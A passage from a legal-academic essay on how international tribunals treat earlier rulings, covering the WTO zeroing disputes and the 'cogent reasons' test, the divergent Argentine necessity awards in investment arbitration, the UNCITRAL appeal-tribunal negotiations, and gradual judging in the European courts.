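Later panels followed the Appellate Body, though reluctantly. The next panel to hear a zeroing case was persuaded by the reasoning of the earlier panels that had refused to do so. Crowley and Howse (2010), in *US–Stainless Steel (Mexico)*, explain that it devised its own test, under which a panel needed only "careful consideration and explanation" to depart from an earlier report. It still followed the Appellate Body because another refusal would lead to another reversal and delay the end of the dispute. The United States lost again on appeal, and Prusa and Vermulst, in *United States – Continued Existence and Application of Zeroing Methodology*, count the resulting report as the Appellate Body's eighth on zeroing. In a later dispute over Brazilian orange juice, the panel also ruled against zeroing, largely out of a desire for stability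 and predictability, according to *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing*.

### What counts as a cogent reason

Panels had little guidance on what would justify a departure until March 2014, when two of them addressed the question in reports issued a day apart. The first panel, in a dispute over China's export restrictions on rare earths, consulted a dictionary and found that a cogent reason is one "able to compel assent or belief". It also looked at how other international courts treat their own decisions and concluded that the threshold for departure was high.

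The second panel, which heard a Chinese complaint against American duties (DS449), gave more specific guidance. *What Are the "Cogent Reasons" that Could Justify Not Following AB Precedent?* quotes its four examples. A panel might depart from the Appellate Body's interpretation if the WTO's members had since adopted a different one, if the interpretation had proved unworkable in some circumstances, if it conflicted with another provision that nobody had raised on appeal, or if it rested on a factual mistake. Reasons that "could support but would not compel" a different reading would not be enough.

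If the honey ruling had come from the Appellate Body, a cheese panel could use several of these reasons to depart from it. The panel might learn that the same staff inspect cheese and test it in the laboratory, so that no ministry can separate the two costs. It might find another article of the treaty that obliges countries to test soft cheese, which neither side in the honey case had mentioned. Or it might discover that the judges in the honey case had misunderstood what the laboratory did. Each of these would give the panel something that the earlier judges did not have. A panel that reached the opposite conclusion from the same text and arguments would find it much harder to justify departing from the ruling.

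It is unclear whether an argument that the earlier ruling was wrong could ever succeed. The DS449 panel did not claim that its list of cogent reasons was complete, and an error obvious enough to compel a different reading might satisfy its test. Ridi (2020), in *United States—Anti-dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber from Canada*, notes that the rare earths panel drew on foreign judgments in which a wrong earlier decision could be sufficient reason to depart from it. Neither panel had to settle the point, because each found no cogent reasons in its own case and followed the Appellate Body.

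### The softwood lumber panel of 2019

In April 2019 a panel departed from earlier rulings in a case Canada had brought over American duties on softwood lumber. The dispute concerned a different use of zeroing, to address what trade lawyers call targeted dumping. In targeted dumping, an exporter sells cheaply to certain customers, or in certain regions or months, and masks this by charging more for other sales. When an authority finds such a pattern and explains why the ordinary methods cannot deal with it, Article 2.4.2 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement lets it compare the average normal value with the prices of individual sales.

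Suppose the two sales at 80 and 120 went to different customers. If the investigator averages the export prices, the margin is nil. If the investigator instead compares each sale with the normal value and adds the results, plus 20 and minus 20, the margin is still nil. The exceptional method therefore makes no difference unless the investigator can keep the expensive sale from offsetting the cheap one. The United States had made this argument, known as mathematical equivalence, for years. The Appellate Body had answered in earlier cases that the results match only under certain assumptions, for instance that both methods use the same average normal value.

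In 2016, in a dispute over Korean washing machines, the Appellate Body ruled that the exception did not permit zeroing. It thought that an authority could expose targeted dumping without zeroing, by including only the unusually low-priced sales in the comparison. One of the three members dissented, but only on zeroing within the pattern of suspicious sales, as the extract in *A Defense of Zeroing* (2016) shows.

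The lumber panel agreed with part of the 2016 ruling and found for Canada on that part, because the text did not allow the United States to combine price differences between customers, regions and periods into a single pattern. But it openly rejected the Appellate Body's view that only unusually low prices could belong to a pattern. It reasoned that an authority should be able to include high prices because they hide the low ones. It also found that authorities could not leave the remaining sales out of the calculation, which was the Appellate Body's way of making the exception useful. It concluded that an authority could instead set the negative results within the pattern to zero, since otherwise the high prices would hide the low ones again. It cited the Appellate Body's own statement in a 1996 case that an interpreter must not reduce parts of a treaty to "redundancy or inutility".

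Crowley and Howse had already argued in 2010 that zeroing might suit cases of this kind. They imagine a foreign firm whose widgets have a normal value of $10. It charges new customers $9, so that they can judge the quality, and returning customers the full price. In its first year it sells 14 widgets at $9 and 12 at $10. The ordinary method gives a duty of 54 cents per widget, which does not fully offset domestic producers' losses, whereas a duty of $1 does. But Crowley and Howse get to $1 by leaving the full-price sales out of the calculation. The formula that the lumber panel used keeps those sales in the total. None of them was above normal value, so there is nothing to set to zero, and the duty would again be 54 cents. The example may support a higher duty on targeted dumping, but not the practice that the panel approved.

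The panel said it had cogent reasons for departing. Ridi regrets that it never said what they were, and Canada made the same complaint on appeal. The most likely one is the argument that the Appellate Body's reading made the exception useless. This argument was serious, and one Appellate Body member had found zeroing permissible in these cases. But the majority had rejected the argument in 2016, so the panel had little new to offer. Under the DS449 panel's approach, this panel would have had to show that the argument compelled a different result. Ridi thinks a cogent reason should be something "over and above the belief that a prior case was wrongly decided", a phrase he takes from the US Supreme Court.

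On the other hand, the lumber panel departed from a much less settled position than the stainless steel panel had. The Appellate Body had ruled against zeroing in every appeal, but it had ruled only once on the method at issue in the lumber case, and by two votes to one. By the standard of jurisprudence constante, the lumber panel's departure in 2019 is easier to accept than the stainless steel panel's in 2007.

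Although the United States had won on zeroing, it asked the panel to delete the reference to cogent reasons when the parties reviewed a draft of the report before publication. The panel refused. USTR's *United States Prevails on “Zeroing” Again* (2019) welcomed the result as the fifth time that a panel had disagreed with the Appellate Body and found that WTO rules did not prohibit zeroing. Canada's appeal was still pending when the Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted the panel's reasons.

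### Why panels might owe the Appellate Body deference

Crowley and Howse make the strongest case for requiring panels to follow the Appellate Body, based on how the two bodies work. Panelists are often government officials who serve for one dispute. The parties have considerable influence over who is chosen, and WTO staff do much to shape panel reports behind the scenes. A panelist who annoys a powerful country may never be appointed again. Appellate Body members must have demonstrated expertise in law and no ties to any government. If a panel and the Appellate Body disagree about what a treaty means, there is some reason to trust the Appellate Body, because it is more independent and better qualified.

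They also point out that any party can appeal without permission. A government that loses because a panel ignored the Appellate Body can therefore have the decision corrected, and the system's designers are unlikely to have expected panels to disregard the Appellate Body's rulings. Investment arbitration has no such appeal, so the argument does not apply to arbitrators. It would also be much weaker at the WTO if nobody were available to hear appeals.

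These arguments show why panels should usually defer, but not that the Appellate Body will be consistent with itself. Three of its seven members decide each appeal, and two groups of three could easily read the same article differently. To guard against this, its working procedures require the three to exchange views with the other four before finishing their report. The three still decide the case, but they hear from colleagues who have dealt with related questions and may hear the next appeal. In the honey case, a member who had worked on food safety might warn that the proposed reading would cause trouble for soft cheese. The three could then write a narrower ruling, leaving no conflict for a later tribunal to resolve. Crowley and Howse think this practice lets the Appellate Body see what an interpretation in one case would mean for many others.

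Members who have discussed every appeal together in the exchange do not decide independently, so it follows from Ten Cate's point about voting that eight reports on zeroing amount to fewer than eight separate opinions. The exchange has not forced members to agree, however, as the 2016 dissent shows. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the February 19, 2009, DSB Meeting* (2009) also drew attention to a separate opinion in the eighth zeroing report. The member who wrote the opinion saw respectable arguments on both sides but thought that the Appellate Body had decided the matter and that the debate had to end. Ten Cate had worried that judges who follow precedent for the sake of consistency would pretend to agree with it, but this member was unusually candid and gave consistency as the reason.

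Crowley and Howse also review economists' work on precedent, which has produced mixed results. In a model by Gennaioli and Shleifer, the legislature does not know what makes a dog dangerous, so it passes a vague law on dog bites and judges fill in the details case by case. The first judge might hold that owners of large dogs must take more care. A later judge has to keep that rule but can distinguish a new case by adding another factor, such as a crowded street. The law gradually improves, though it never becomes as good as one that took everything into account from the start. If judges can overrule each other instead, the law swings back and forth and seldom settles. In other models, precedent helps because it makes courts more likely to treat similar cases alike, or because it discourages judges from rescuing people who took foolish risks.

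Those models concern national courts. Crowley and Howse consider Maggi and Staiger's model the closest to the WTO, and its result is the opposite. The model assumes that the tribunal has imperfect information about which trade policy would be best. When its rulings set precedents, governments have more to gain from misleading it, so importing countries defend protection that they cannot justify and exporting countries attack protection that is reasonable. Precedent also saves the cost of arguing the same question repeatedly, but on realistic assumptions about the tribunal's information, the harm is likely to exceed the saving.

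The economics therefore gives little support to the legal half of the same article, though the two conflict less directly than they seem to. As Crowley and Howse describe it, the Maggi and Staiger model is about whether a single tribunal's rulings should govern later cases. It does not compare panels that obey an appeal court with panels that defy it. If the Appellate Body is going to repeat its rulings anyway, a panel that refuses to follow them only prolongs the dispute. The model therefore supports having the Appellate Body reconsider its own decisions more than it supports having panels ignore them.

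### Whether the test is stare decisis under another name

Critics noticed at once that the Appellate Body had left panels little room to depart from its rulings. *The Role of Precedent at the WTO* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, summarized the message to panels as that they need not treat earlier reports as precedent but must follow them anyway. It quoted an anonymous commenter who thought the test circular because the Appellate Body would already have accepted any persuasive reasons a panel had, so reasons it had not accepted could not be cogent.

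Bacchus and Lester disagree. Bacchus was one of the Appellate Body's first members and later its chairman, so he is defending an institution he helped to build, but their reading of the 2008 report is careful. They see "absent cogent reasons" as a restatement of what the Appellate Body had said since 2001, that it expected panels to follow its rulings when the issues were the same. Panels remained free to depart from those rulings, and the 2019 panel did. Giorgio Sacerdoti, who sat on the 2008 appeal, has also said that the ruling did not establish precedent in the common-law sense.

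They also argue that the test hardly differs from the one the United States prefers, under which panels follow earlier reports only if they find them persuasive. A cogent reason is by definition a persuasive one, so they expect the two tests to produce the same results. They overstate the similarity. Rob McDougall, a Canadian trade official whose reply they quote, pointed out that the tests have opposite defaults. A panel applying the cogent reasons test follows a ruling unless it has a reason not to, while a panel applying the American test needs a reason to follow it. Suppose the cheese panel thinks the arguments against the honey ruling are slightly stronger than those for it. It would reject the ruling under the American test but follow it under the cogent reasons test. The DS449 panel took the same view of cogent reasons, holding that reasons which merely supported a different reading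 were not enough.

Bacchus and Lester are more persuasive when they deny that the test amounts to binding precedent. The charge of circularity holds only if the Appellate Body has already considered the panel's reasons for departing. The stainless steel panel mostly repeated arguments the Appellate Body had rejected, but another panel might find an overlooked provision or a mistake of fact. A WTO panel could act on such a discovery at once, whereas an English trial judge would usually still have to follow the Court of Appeal and leave the correction to a higher court. When the stainless steel panel refused to follow the Appellate Body without any such discovery, the Appellate Body reversed it but declined to find that it had broken a legal duty.

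While appeals were available, the difference between this rule and binding precedent was mostly theoretical for a panel with no new arguments. A panel that defied the Appellate Body could expect to be reversed, much as a lower court in London or New York could. The International Law Commission's phrase, "a functional equivalent to a rule of binding precedent", seems about right for that situation. Bacchus and Lester would answer that this is what an appeal court is for. Before 1995, GATT panels had disagreed about basic questions, such as which foreign and domestic products a country had to treat alike, and governments could not tell what their obligations were.

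Bacchus and Lester also draw support from the sentence in the Dispute Settlement Understanding under which rulings cannot add to or diminish members' rights. The United States cites the same sentence against precedent. Bacchus and Lester infer from it that judges may not change WTO law, so the law must mean the same thing in every case until the members amend it. If two tribunals read a provision differently, at least one of them must have added to or diminished members' rights. But this does not show which one did, and if the first tribunal was wrong, following it repeats the error.

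Governments tried to find wording both sides could accept. A draft of November 2019, prepared under the New Zealand ambassador David Walker, stated that WTO disputes do not create precedent, that consistency has "significant value", and that panels should take earlier reports into account as far as they find them relevant. This would have returned the law to roughly its 1996 position. The United States was not satisfied, and Bacchus and Lester complain that it never explained when it thought the Appellate Body should depart from its past reasoning.

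In principle the 2008 test applies to the Appellate Body as well as to panels, but Bacchus and Lester write that the Appellate Body may never have seen a compelling reason to overrule one of its earlier rulings. Crowley and Howse suggest another explanation. After panels refused to follow its rulings on zeroing, any change of mind would have looked like giving in to political pressure, so the Appellate Body could protect its independence only by never reversing itself. They regret this, because a court sometimes needs to correct its mistakes openly. WTO members could have corrected mistakes instead by adopting an official interpretation, but they have never adopted one.

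## The view that earlier awards persuade but never oblige: investment arbitration

Unlike a WTO panel that defied the Appellate Body, an investment tribunal that rejects an earlier award does not risk reversal on appeal. Arbitrators still cite earlier awards at length. Most say that these awards can persuade but not bind them, while a few accept a duty to follow a settled line of awards. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, five tribunals considered the same defense under the same treaty, and their decisions ranged from rejecting it outright to accepting it almost completely.

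### Why no tribunal can settle a question for the next

Many of the thousands of investment treaties use nearly the same words, but those words can mean different things if the treaties differ in context, purpose or negotiating history, as Schreuer and Weiniger argue in an article that Chen cites. Suppose the honey and cheese treaties both mention "the cost of inspecting", but the negotiators of the cheese treaty recorded that they meant to include laboratories. A tribunal that copied the honey ruling would misread the cheese treaty.

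The ICSID Convention gives earlier awards no formal place either. Article 42 tells a tribunal to apply the law the parties have agreed on or, if they have not agreed, the host state's law and international law. Arbitrators also have little reason to care about coherence between awards, since other people will usually decide the next case. Overlapping membership between tribunals did not make up for this in the Argentine cases.

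Article 52 of the Convention lets a committee annul an award if the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers, failed to give reasons, was improperly constituted, included a corrupt member or seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure. A committee could annul the honey tribunal's award if the tribunal had decided the case under the wrong treaty, but not if it had merely misread the right one. A committee cannot replace an annulled award with its own decision, so an investor who still wants compensation must start again before a new tribunal. Because each committee serves for a single case, committees can disagree with one another, as tribunals do.

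Arbitrators cite earlier awards largely because the treaties give them little else to work with. Investors most often invoke the promise of "fair and equitable treatment", but an arbitrator can hardly tell from those words alone what a government may do. An earlier award at least shows how someone else applied them. Arbitrators also have far more awards to cite than they once did. According to Chen, ICSID had four cases pending in 1995 and about 150 in 2012.

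### From considering earlier awards to a duty to follow them

The *SGS* cases show that tribunals could disagree openly. SGS, a Swiss company that inspects goods before shipment, claimed that Pakistan and the Philippines had each failed to pay it under an inspection contract. Both countries' treaties with Switzerland contained an umbrella clause, in which a state promises to honor its commitments to investors. In August 2003 the Pakistan tribunal refused to treat every breach of contract as a breach of the treaty, partly because it feared that doing so would bring too many ordinary commercial claims.

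Five months later the Philippines tribunal held that its umbrella clause did cover contracts. It noted that this clause was worded more clearly than Pakistan's and could have distinguished the earlier case on that basis, but it also explained why it found the Pakistan tribunal's reasoning unconvincing. It thought tribunals should generally try to be consistent, but left it to a future jurisprudence constante to resolve the disagreement. The tribunal nevertheless suspended SGS's claim until the Philippine courts, which the contract had designated for disputes, could establish what the government owed.

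Other tribunals were less combative but conceded little more. In April 2005 the tribunal in *AES v. Argentina* wrote that "each tribunal remains sovereign" but could adopt an earlier solution if it shared the views behind it. In *Bayindir v. Pakistan*, a Turkish builder's claim over a motorway contract, the tribunal held in November 2005 that earlier decisions did not bind it but it would consider them carefully where appropriate. The tribunal in *El Paso v. Argentina* took a similar position in 2006, partly because both parties had relied heavily on precedent.

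The tribunal in *Saipem v. Bangladesh*, a case about an Italian company's pipeline contract, went much further in March 2007. It agreed that earlier decisions did not bind it, but believed it had "a duty to adopt solutions established in a series of consistent cases" unless there were compelling grounds not to. It also believed it had a duty to contribute to the harmonious development of investment law, subject to the treaty's wording and the facts of the case.

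Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, a Swiss arbitrator and law professor, presided over both the *Bayindir* and the *Saipem* tribunals. Between the two decisions, she defended such a duty in a lecture, *Arbitral Precedent: Dream, Necessity or Excuse?* As Chen and Jarrett and colleagues report her argument, arbitrators have more law to make where the existing rules are less developed. Commercial arbitrators can usually apply well-developed national contract law. Investment arbitrators have to work out what "fair and equitable" means, so in effect they create the rules that governments and companies must follow. But she argued that a rule is not really law unless it is "consistently applied so as to be predictable". She concluded that arbitrators therefore have a moral obligation to follow precedent, though not a legal one.

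This is a good argument for arbitrators as a group to be consistent, but it is less clear what it requires of any one of them. As Chen points out, a tribunal that defers to earlier awards makes the law no more predictable if the next tribunal is free to ignore them. Kaufmann-Kohler could answer that all arbitrators have the same duty, but nobody can enforce it, and some of her colleagues do not accept it. When Kaufmann-Kohler used the *Saipem* formula again in *Burlington v. Ecuador* in 2010, her fellow arbitrator Brigitte Stern recorded that she would decide each case on its own merits whatever the trend.

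Commentators disagree about whom an arbitrator works for. Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel, who had sat with Kaufmann-Kohler in *Bayindir*, wrote in 2012 that arbitrators get their mandate from the parties and should decide the relief sought, "no less, but also no more". Chen thinks arbitrators also serve a wider system, and points out that lawyers for both investors and states constantly cite earlier awards. This is weak evidence, because lawyers cite whatever will help them win. Chen also notes that governments have told the United Nations that they want predictable decisions, which is stronger evidence.

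The value of a duty to follow a series of cases also depends on how sound those cases are. Chen's best example concerns most-favored-nation clauses, in which a state promises to treat investors from a partner country no worse than investors from anywhere else. When an investor's own treaty lacks a protection, many tribunals have let the investor use such a clause to import it from a treaty the state signed with a third country. Chen relies on a history by Batifort and Heath to explain how this became the accepted view. After *Maffezini v. Spain* in 2000, tribunals disagreed about whether investors could import better procedures for bringing claims, but both sides assumed in passing that importing substantive protections was uncontroversial. In 2004 the tribunal in *MTD v. Chile* allowed an investor to import substantive protections after a single paragraph of analysis, and a tribunal in a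 2010 case against Jordan did so in a one-sentence footnote.

In 2016 the tribunal in *İçkale v. Turkmenistan* closely examined a clause promising equal treatment "in similar situations" and concluded that an investor had to show that the state had actually treated another foreign investor better. More favourable wording in another treaty was not enough. The *Bayindir* tribunal, considering a clause with the same phrase in its final award of 2009, had cited *MTD* in support of the usual view. Scholars still dispute which reading is right, and Chen accepts that several early tribunals reached the usual view independently. But under the *Saipem* formula, the *İçkale* tribunal would have needed compelling grounds to reject a consensus that hardly anyone had argued for.

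### One crisis and five tribunals

A 1991 Argentine law fixed the peso at one US dollar. When the government privatized the gas industry the next year, it attracted foreign buyers by setting tariffs in dollars and adjusting them for American inflation. At the end of 2001 the economy collapsed. The government restricted bank withdrawals and defaulted on its debt, and the country went through five presidents in two weeks. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the link to the dollar and converted the gas tariffs into pesos at the old one-to-one rate. The peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value, which ruined the investments of several American companies.

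CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra, which all owned shares in Argentine gas companies, brought claims under the 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Their tribunals agreed that Argentina had denied them fair and equitable treatment. Chen attributes this agreement partly to precedent. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a dispute over an operating permit, the tribunal had written that investors expect a state to act consistently, "free from ambiguity and totally transparently". That tribunal could have decided the case on transparency alone. The *CMS* tribunal relied on *Tecmed*'s broader definition of fair and equitable treatment to hold that a state could violate the treaty by changing its legal framework, even in good faith.

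The tribunals disagreed about Argentina's defense of necessity, which rested on two rules. Article XI of the treaty allowed measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for the protection of a state's essential security interests. Customary international law also excuses a breach committed out of necessity, but on the much stricter conditions in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and the state must not have contributed to the emergency.

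If Article XI did not include these strict conditions, Argentina did not have to show that its emergency law was the only possible response. Measures covered by Article XI would also not violate the treaty, so Argentina would owe nothing for them. The customary rule only excuses a violation and leaves open whether the state must still pay compensation.

| Case | Ruling on necessity | Damages | Annulment |
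|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* | Rejected, May 2005 | $133.2 million | Award largely upheld, September 2007 |
| *LG&E* | Accepted for about 17 months, October 2006 | $57.4 million | No ruling |
| *Enron* | Rejected, May 2007 | $106.2 million | Necessity findings and damages annulled, July 2010 |
| *Sempra* | Rejected, September 2007 | $128.3 million | Annulled in full, June 2010 |
| *Continental Casualty* | Accepted for most measures, September 2008 | $2.8 million | Upheld, September 2011 |

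The *CMS* tribunal read the strict conditions of the customary rule into Article XI. It accepted that the crisis was severe, but not that it had amounted to total economic and social collapse. It also found that Argentina had other options and that its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis.

The *LG&E* tribunal found that Argentina had faced a threat of total collapse in the same months. It began with Article XI and used the customary rule only to confirm its conclusion. It also put the burden on the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and found that they had not proved it. Argentina therefore owed LG&E nothing for losses between December 2001 and April 2003, but had to pay for the period after the emergency ended.

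The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals returned to the approach in *CMS*. The *Sempra* tribunal acknowledged that *LG&E* had reached the opposite conclusion, and replied in a few sentences that, like the *CMS* and *Enron* tribunals, it was not persuaded that the crisis justified the defense.

Continental Casualty was an American insurer whose Argentine subsidiary had lost money on bank deposits and government debt. The president of its tribunal was Giorgio Sacerdoti, who had sat on the stainless steel appeal at the WTO earlier that year. The tribunal treated Article XI as separate from the customary rule and took the meaning of "necessary" from WTO cases on a similarly worded exception in trade law. Under that test, a measure can be necessary if it contributes materially to its goal and the state has no reasonable alternative. The tribunal accepted the defense for nearly all of Argentina's measures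 and made it pay only for a restructuring of treasury bills that came long after the worst of the crisis.

Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three tribunals that issued the awards against Argentina. By Ten Cate's reasoning about independent votes, those awards should count for less than three separate opinions. Two other arbitrators joined awards on both sides of the question. Francisco Rezek joined in rejecting the defense in *CMS* and in accepting it in *LG&E*. Albert Jan van den Berg joined in accepting it in *LG&E* and, seven months later, in rejecting it in *Enron*. Neither published a separate opinion to explain why. The evidence and arguments may have differed from case to case, and arbitrators sometimes compromise to reach a unanimous award, but a company comparing *LG&E* and *Enron* could not have told which explanation was right.

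### What the annulment committees could correct

Argentina asked for the annulment of the *CMS* award, and in September 2007 the committee found serious legal errors in it. The tribunal had confused Article XI of the treaty, which defines what the state promised, with a customary rule that excuses a broken promise, so it never properly asked whether Article XI applied. The committee said that a court of appeal would have had to reconsider the award on this ground. But the committee was not a court of appeal, and it found that the tribunal had not manifestly exceeded its powers, because it had applied Article XI, if only "cryptically and defectively". The committee annulled the finding on the umbrella clause because the tribunal had not explained it, but this did not change the damages, and Argentina still owed CMS $133.2 million.

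The *Sempra* tribunal issued its award three days after the *CMS* annulment decision, too late to take it into account, and made much the same mistake. In 2010 a different committee annulled the whole award, reasoning that a tribunal that looks only at the customary rule has failed to apply Article XI and so has manifestly exceeded its powers. Sempra therefore lost its damages, although CMS had kept its own. It is hard to see a difference between the two awards large enough to justify this, since both tribunals had let the customary rule decide the question.

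The *Enron* committee annulled the findings on necessity for a different reason: the tribunal had accepted an economist's opinion that Argentina had other options without first deciding what "the only way" meant in law. The tribunal had not said, for example, whether a policy that would have worked only half as well counted as an alternative. The committee did not object to the link between Article XI and the customary rule. Its review was more demanding than the *CMS* committee's, and it came close to correcting an error of law, which the Convention does not permit. Annulment therefore left the five cases inconsistent and added a disagreement about how closely committees may review awards.

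A year after the *CMS* committee's decision, the *Continental Casualty* tribunal treated Article XI and the customary rule separately, as the committee had said a tribunal should. The committee's criticism was not binding, so it influenced the tribunal in the way that defenders of persuasive authority hope earlier decisions will. But the matter remained unsettled, and in 2011 a majority of the *El Paso* tribunal rejected Argentina's defense because it found that Argentina had contributed to the crisis.

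### Whether a duty to answer earlier awards would have helped

Chen proposes that tribunals be skeptical of early awards but defer once a real consensus has formed, a position between Ten Cate's and Kaufmann-Kohler's. Under this proposal, a tribunal that thinks an earlier award is wrong should explain why, rather than avoid the issue by distinguishing the case on its facts. Distinguishing is easy and polite, but it leaves bad reasoning in place and can even seem to endorse it. Tribunals should also be willing to write more broadly than the dispute requires, since no high court will draw their scattered rulings together.

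Chen would let tribunals depart from a consensus that clearly conflicts with what the treaty's parties intended. He therefore thinks tribunals may reopen the question of most-favored-nation clauses, where the objection concerns the treaty's words. He thinks tribunals adopted the *Tecmed* definition of "fair and equitable" too quickly, but he would keep it because the phrase is too open-ended to show that the definition is wrong, and investors now rely on it. The distinction is useful but not very stable, because a government that objects to *Tecmed* will also argue from intention, saying that it never meant "fair and equitable" to include a promise not to change its laws.

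The *Saipem* duty to follow a series of consistent cases would have had little effect in the Argentine cases, because no such series existed. There was one earlier award on the question when the *LG&E* tribunal decided, and there were two conflicting awards by the time of *Enron*. Chen's rule would have applied from the start, because it requires a tribunal to answer even a single earlier award.

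The *LG&E* tribunal never explained where it thought the necessity ruling in *CMS* had gone wrong. Doing so would have required it to separate three disagreements: the legal question of whether Article XI contained the strict customary conditions, who had to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and how bad the crisis had been. The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals would then have had an argument to answer on each point, and might have corrected the legal error before any committee pointed it out. Rezek and van den Berg would also have found it harder to sign opposite rulings without explaining why.

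Even so, a tribunal can answer an earlier award thoroughly and still disagree with it, as the *SGS v. Philippines* tribunal did, leaving two conflicting readings of the umbrella clause. Chen expects debate to produce agreement over time, but later agreement does not help the companies in the early cases. This matters most when many claims arise from one event. By the time tribunals had reached a common view of the Argentine crisis through debate, they would have decided most of the claims about it. A duty to answer earlier awards would have added little work for the tribunals and improved their rulings, but CMS and LG&E could still have received opposite answers about the same law.

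Tribunals seem unlikely to adopt such a habit without prompting. Chen criticizes the *Continental Casualty* tribunal for declining to evaluate earlier awards on fair and equitable treatment on the ground that their facts were different. In the same award, the tribunal dealt carefully with Article XI. Jarrett and colleagues report that tribunals even cite awards that committees or courts have annulled.

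### What an appeal court would change

Jarrett and colleagues wrote their 2026 concept paper for governments negotiating reforms to this system. They consider what a rule of precedent could look like under three designs. If governments keep temporary tribunals without an appeal, their treaties could either treat earlier awards as merely persuasive or require tribunals to follow a consistent series of awards unless they have compelling reasons not to. Jarrett and colleagues favor the second option because it would make the law somewhat more predictable and would leave arbitrators free until a series had formed. They concede that people would argue about when that had happened.

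If governments add a permanent appeal body, a single ruling from it, rather than a series, could be enough for tribunals to follow, because the body would rank above them. The paper warns against treating appeal rulings as merely persuasive, citing the WTO's experience with zeroing. It suggests that governments could make the rulings binding but let tribunals depart from them for cogent reasons.

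The third design is a standing court that hears all the cases itself. It could treat its own past decisions as persuasive, as the International Court of Justice does, or as binding unless it has cogent reasons to depart from them. Jarrett and colleagues expect the choice of wording to matter less than who the judges are. A small group of judges with long, single terms would probably follow precedent closely under either rule.

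An appeal on points of law would have helped in the Argentine cases. The *CMS* committee said what a court of appeal would have done, and a binding ruling that Article XI was separate from the customary rule could have governed the later cases. Such a ruling would have been slow to arrive, since the committee's decision came more than two years after the *CMS* award. The *LG&E* and *Enron* tribunals ruled in the meantime, but their rulings could also have been appealed.

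Jarrett and colleagues note that only legal reasoning can become precedent. Whether Argentina had a workable alternative in January 2002 was largely a question of fact, so two tribunals that agreed on the law could still have reached different conclusions because they believed different economists. To rule that out, one tribunal would have had to hear all the claims together.

### The United Nations negotiations

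Governments have been negotiating reform since 2017 in a working group of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). In September 2025 they agreed to draft separate statutes for a permanent tribunal of first instance and a permanent appeal tribunal, so that a state could join one without the other. The following month, the UNCITRAL secretariat circulated the *Draft statute of a permanent appellate tribunal for international investment disputes* (2025).

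UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) describes the March 2026 discussions in Vienna. Delegates broadly accepted that the appeal tribunal could hear appeals from the new permanent tribunal, ICSID tribunals and other arbitral tribunals. They also generally supported making appeal the only remedy once the parties had consented to it, so that a loser could not seek annulment as well. They disagreed about whether to limit appeals to treaty claims or to include claims under contracts and national laws. Governments could take part in the drafting without committing to join or even agreeing that the tribunals were a good idea.

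ICSID awards are the hardest to open to appeal, because the ICSID Convention bans appeals. The delegates discussed letting a group of member states change the Convention among themselves, leaving it unchanged for the others. ICSID's secretariat presented the possibility but took no position on whether it was lawful or wise. If they did this, some ICSID awards would be open to appeal and others only to annulment.

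Some delegations also insisted that the new tribunals respect the choice of states that do not want the tribunals to interpret their treaties. Limits on jurisdiction can only partly achieve this. Arbitrators already cite awards made under other countries' treaties, and they would probably give even more weight to a ruling from a permanent appeal tribunal. A state that stayed out could therefore still have the tribunal's reading of a common clause quoted against it.

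Progress has been slow, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026). At its session of June and July 2026, the full Commission adopted eleven procedural provisions for investment cases and approved the statute of a center to advise poorer countries, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by observers from ICLRC, a Russian legal research center. The Commission left the statutes of the two tribunals for the coming year. In August, Singapore announced that it would bid to host an investment tribunal, according to CNA's *Singapore to put forward bid to host international tribunal for investment disputes* (2026). Delegates met informally in Viet Nam in September, and IOMed, an intergovernmental mediation body, attended as an observer (IOMed, 2026).

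As of December 2026, the appeal tribunal exists only as a draft. The working group scheduled its October session for procedural rules and the calculation of damages. It is due to return to the two statutes in Vienna in January 2027 and to try to finish its texts in New York in March. Inconsistent awards were among the original reasons for the negotiations, but Jarrett and colleagues found in March 2026 that inconsistency had become a lower priority. They expect governments will soon have to decide what weight later tribunals should give to earlier rulings.

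## The view that courts win acceptance by moving gradually: the human rights courts

No international court has a police force, so a ruling changes little unless ministers, parliaments and national judges act on it. Supporters of gradual judging argue that a court wins their cooperation by developing the law in small steps and watching how governments react to each one. This method depends on precedent, because the steps add up only if later judges build on earlier rulings.

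### A theory drawn from two European courts

In *Toward a Theory of Effective Supranational Adjudication*, Helfer and Slaughter (1997) asked how two European courts had persuaded governments to obey their rulings almost as reliably as those of national courts, and whether courts elsewhere could copy the method. The two were the European Court of Human Rights and the European Court of Justice, which interprets the law of what is now the European Union.

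Helfer and Slaughter answered with a checklist of thirteen factors. Governments control four of them, including who the judges are and how many cases the court can handle. Judges control six, including the quality of their reasoning and incrementalism, the practice of developing doctrine in small steps with attention to what the governments concerned will accept. Often neither controls the other three, such as how similar the member countries are. Helfer and Slaughter drew the list from what judges and scholars had said about two successful courts. They did not test it, and they acknowledged that a proper test would need courts with more varied results. We therefore cannot conclude from the list whether moving gradually made the two courts successful.

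Helfer and Slaughter's list includes precedent as part of good legal reasoning. They argue that a court that follows its earlier decisions lets outsiders check whether the judges are keeping to their own rules. They add that later decisions "can only be as good or bad as their predecessors", which is close to Ten Cate's complaint about investment awards.

Two of the factors conflict, because a court has to show its independence by ruling against governments without driving them away. Helfer and Slaughter warn that judges on a new court may come to think of neutrality as "avoiding political confrontation" and stop reminding governments of their obligations. They propose that judges always decide on a principle they could apply to other cases, while choosing wording and procedures that make it easier to accept.

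They trace the European Court of Justice's technique to John Marshall, an early Chief Justice of the United States. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Marshall claimed the power to strike down unconstitutional laws in a case that the government won, so the president had no order to disobey. The European judges likewise announced principles in cases where they ruled for the party most likely to object. In *Costa v. ENEL* (1964), an Italian lawyer had refused to pay his electricity bill in protest at the industry's nationalization. The Court declared that European law prevails over conflicting national law but left the nationalization in place. Later judges could then cite the principle when ruling against governments.

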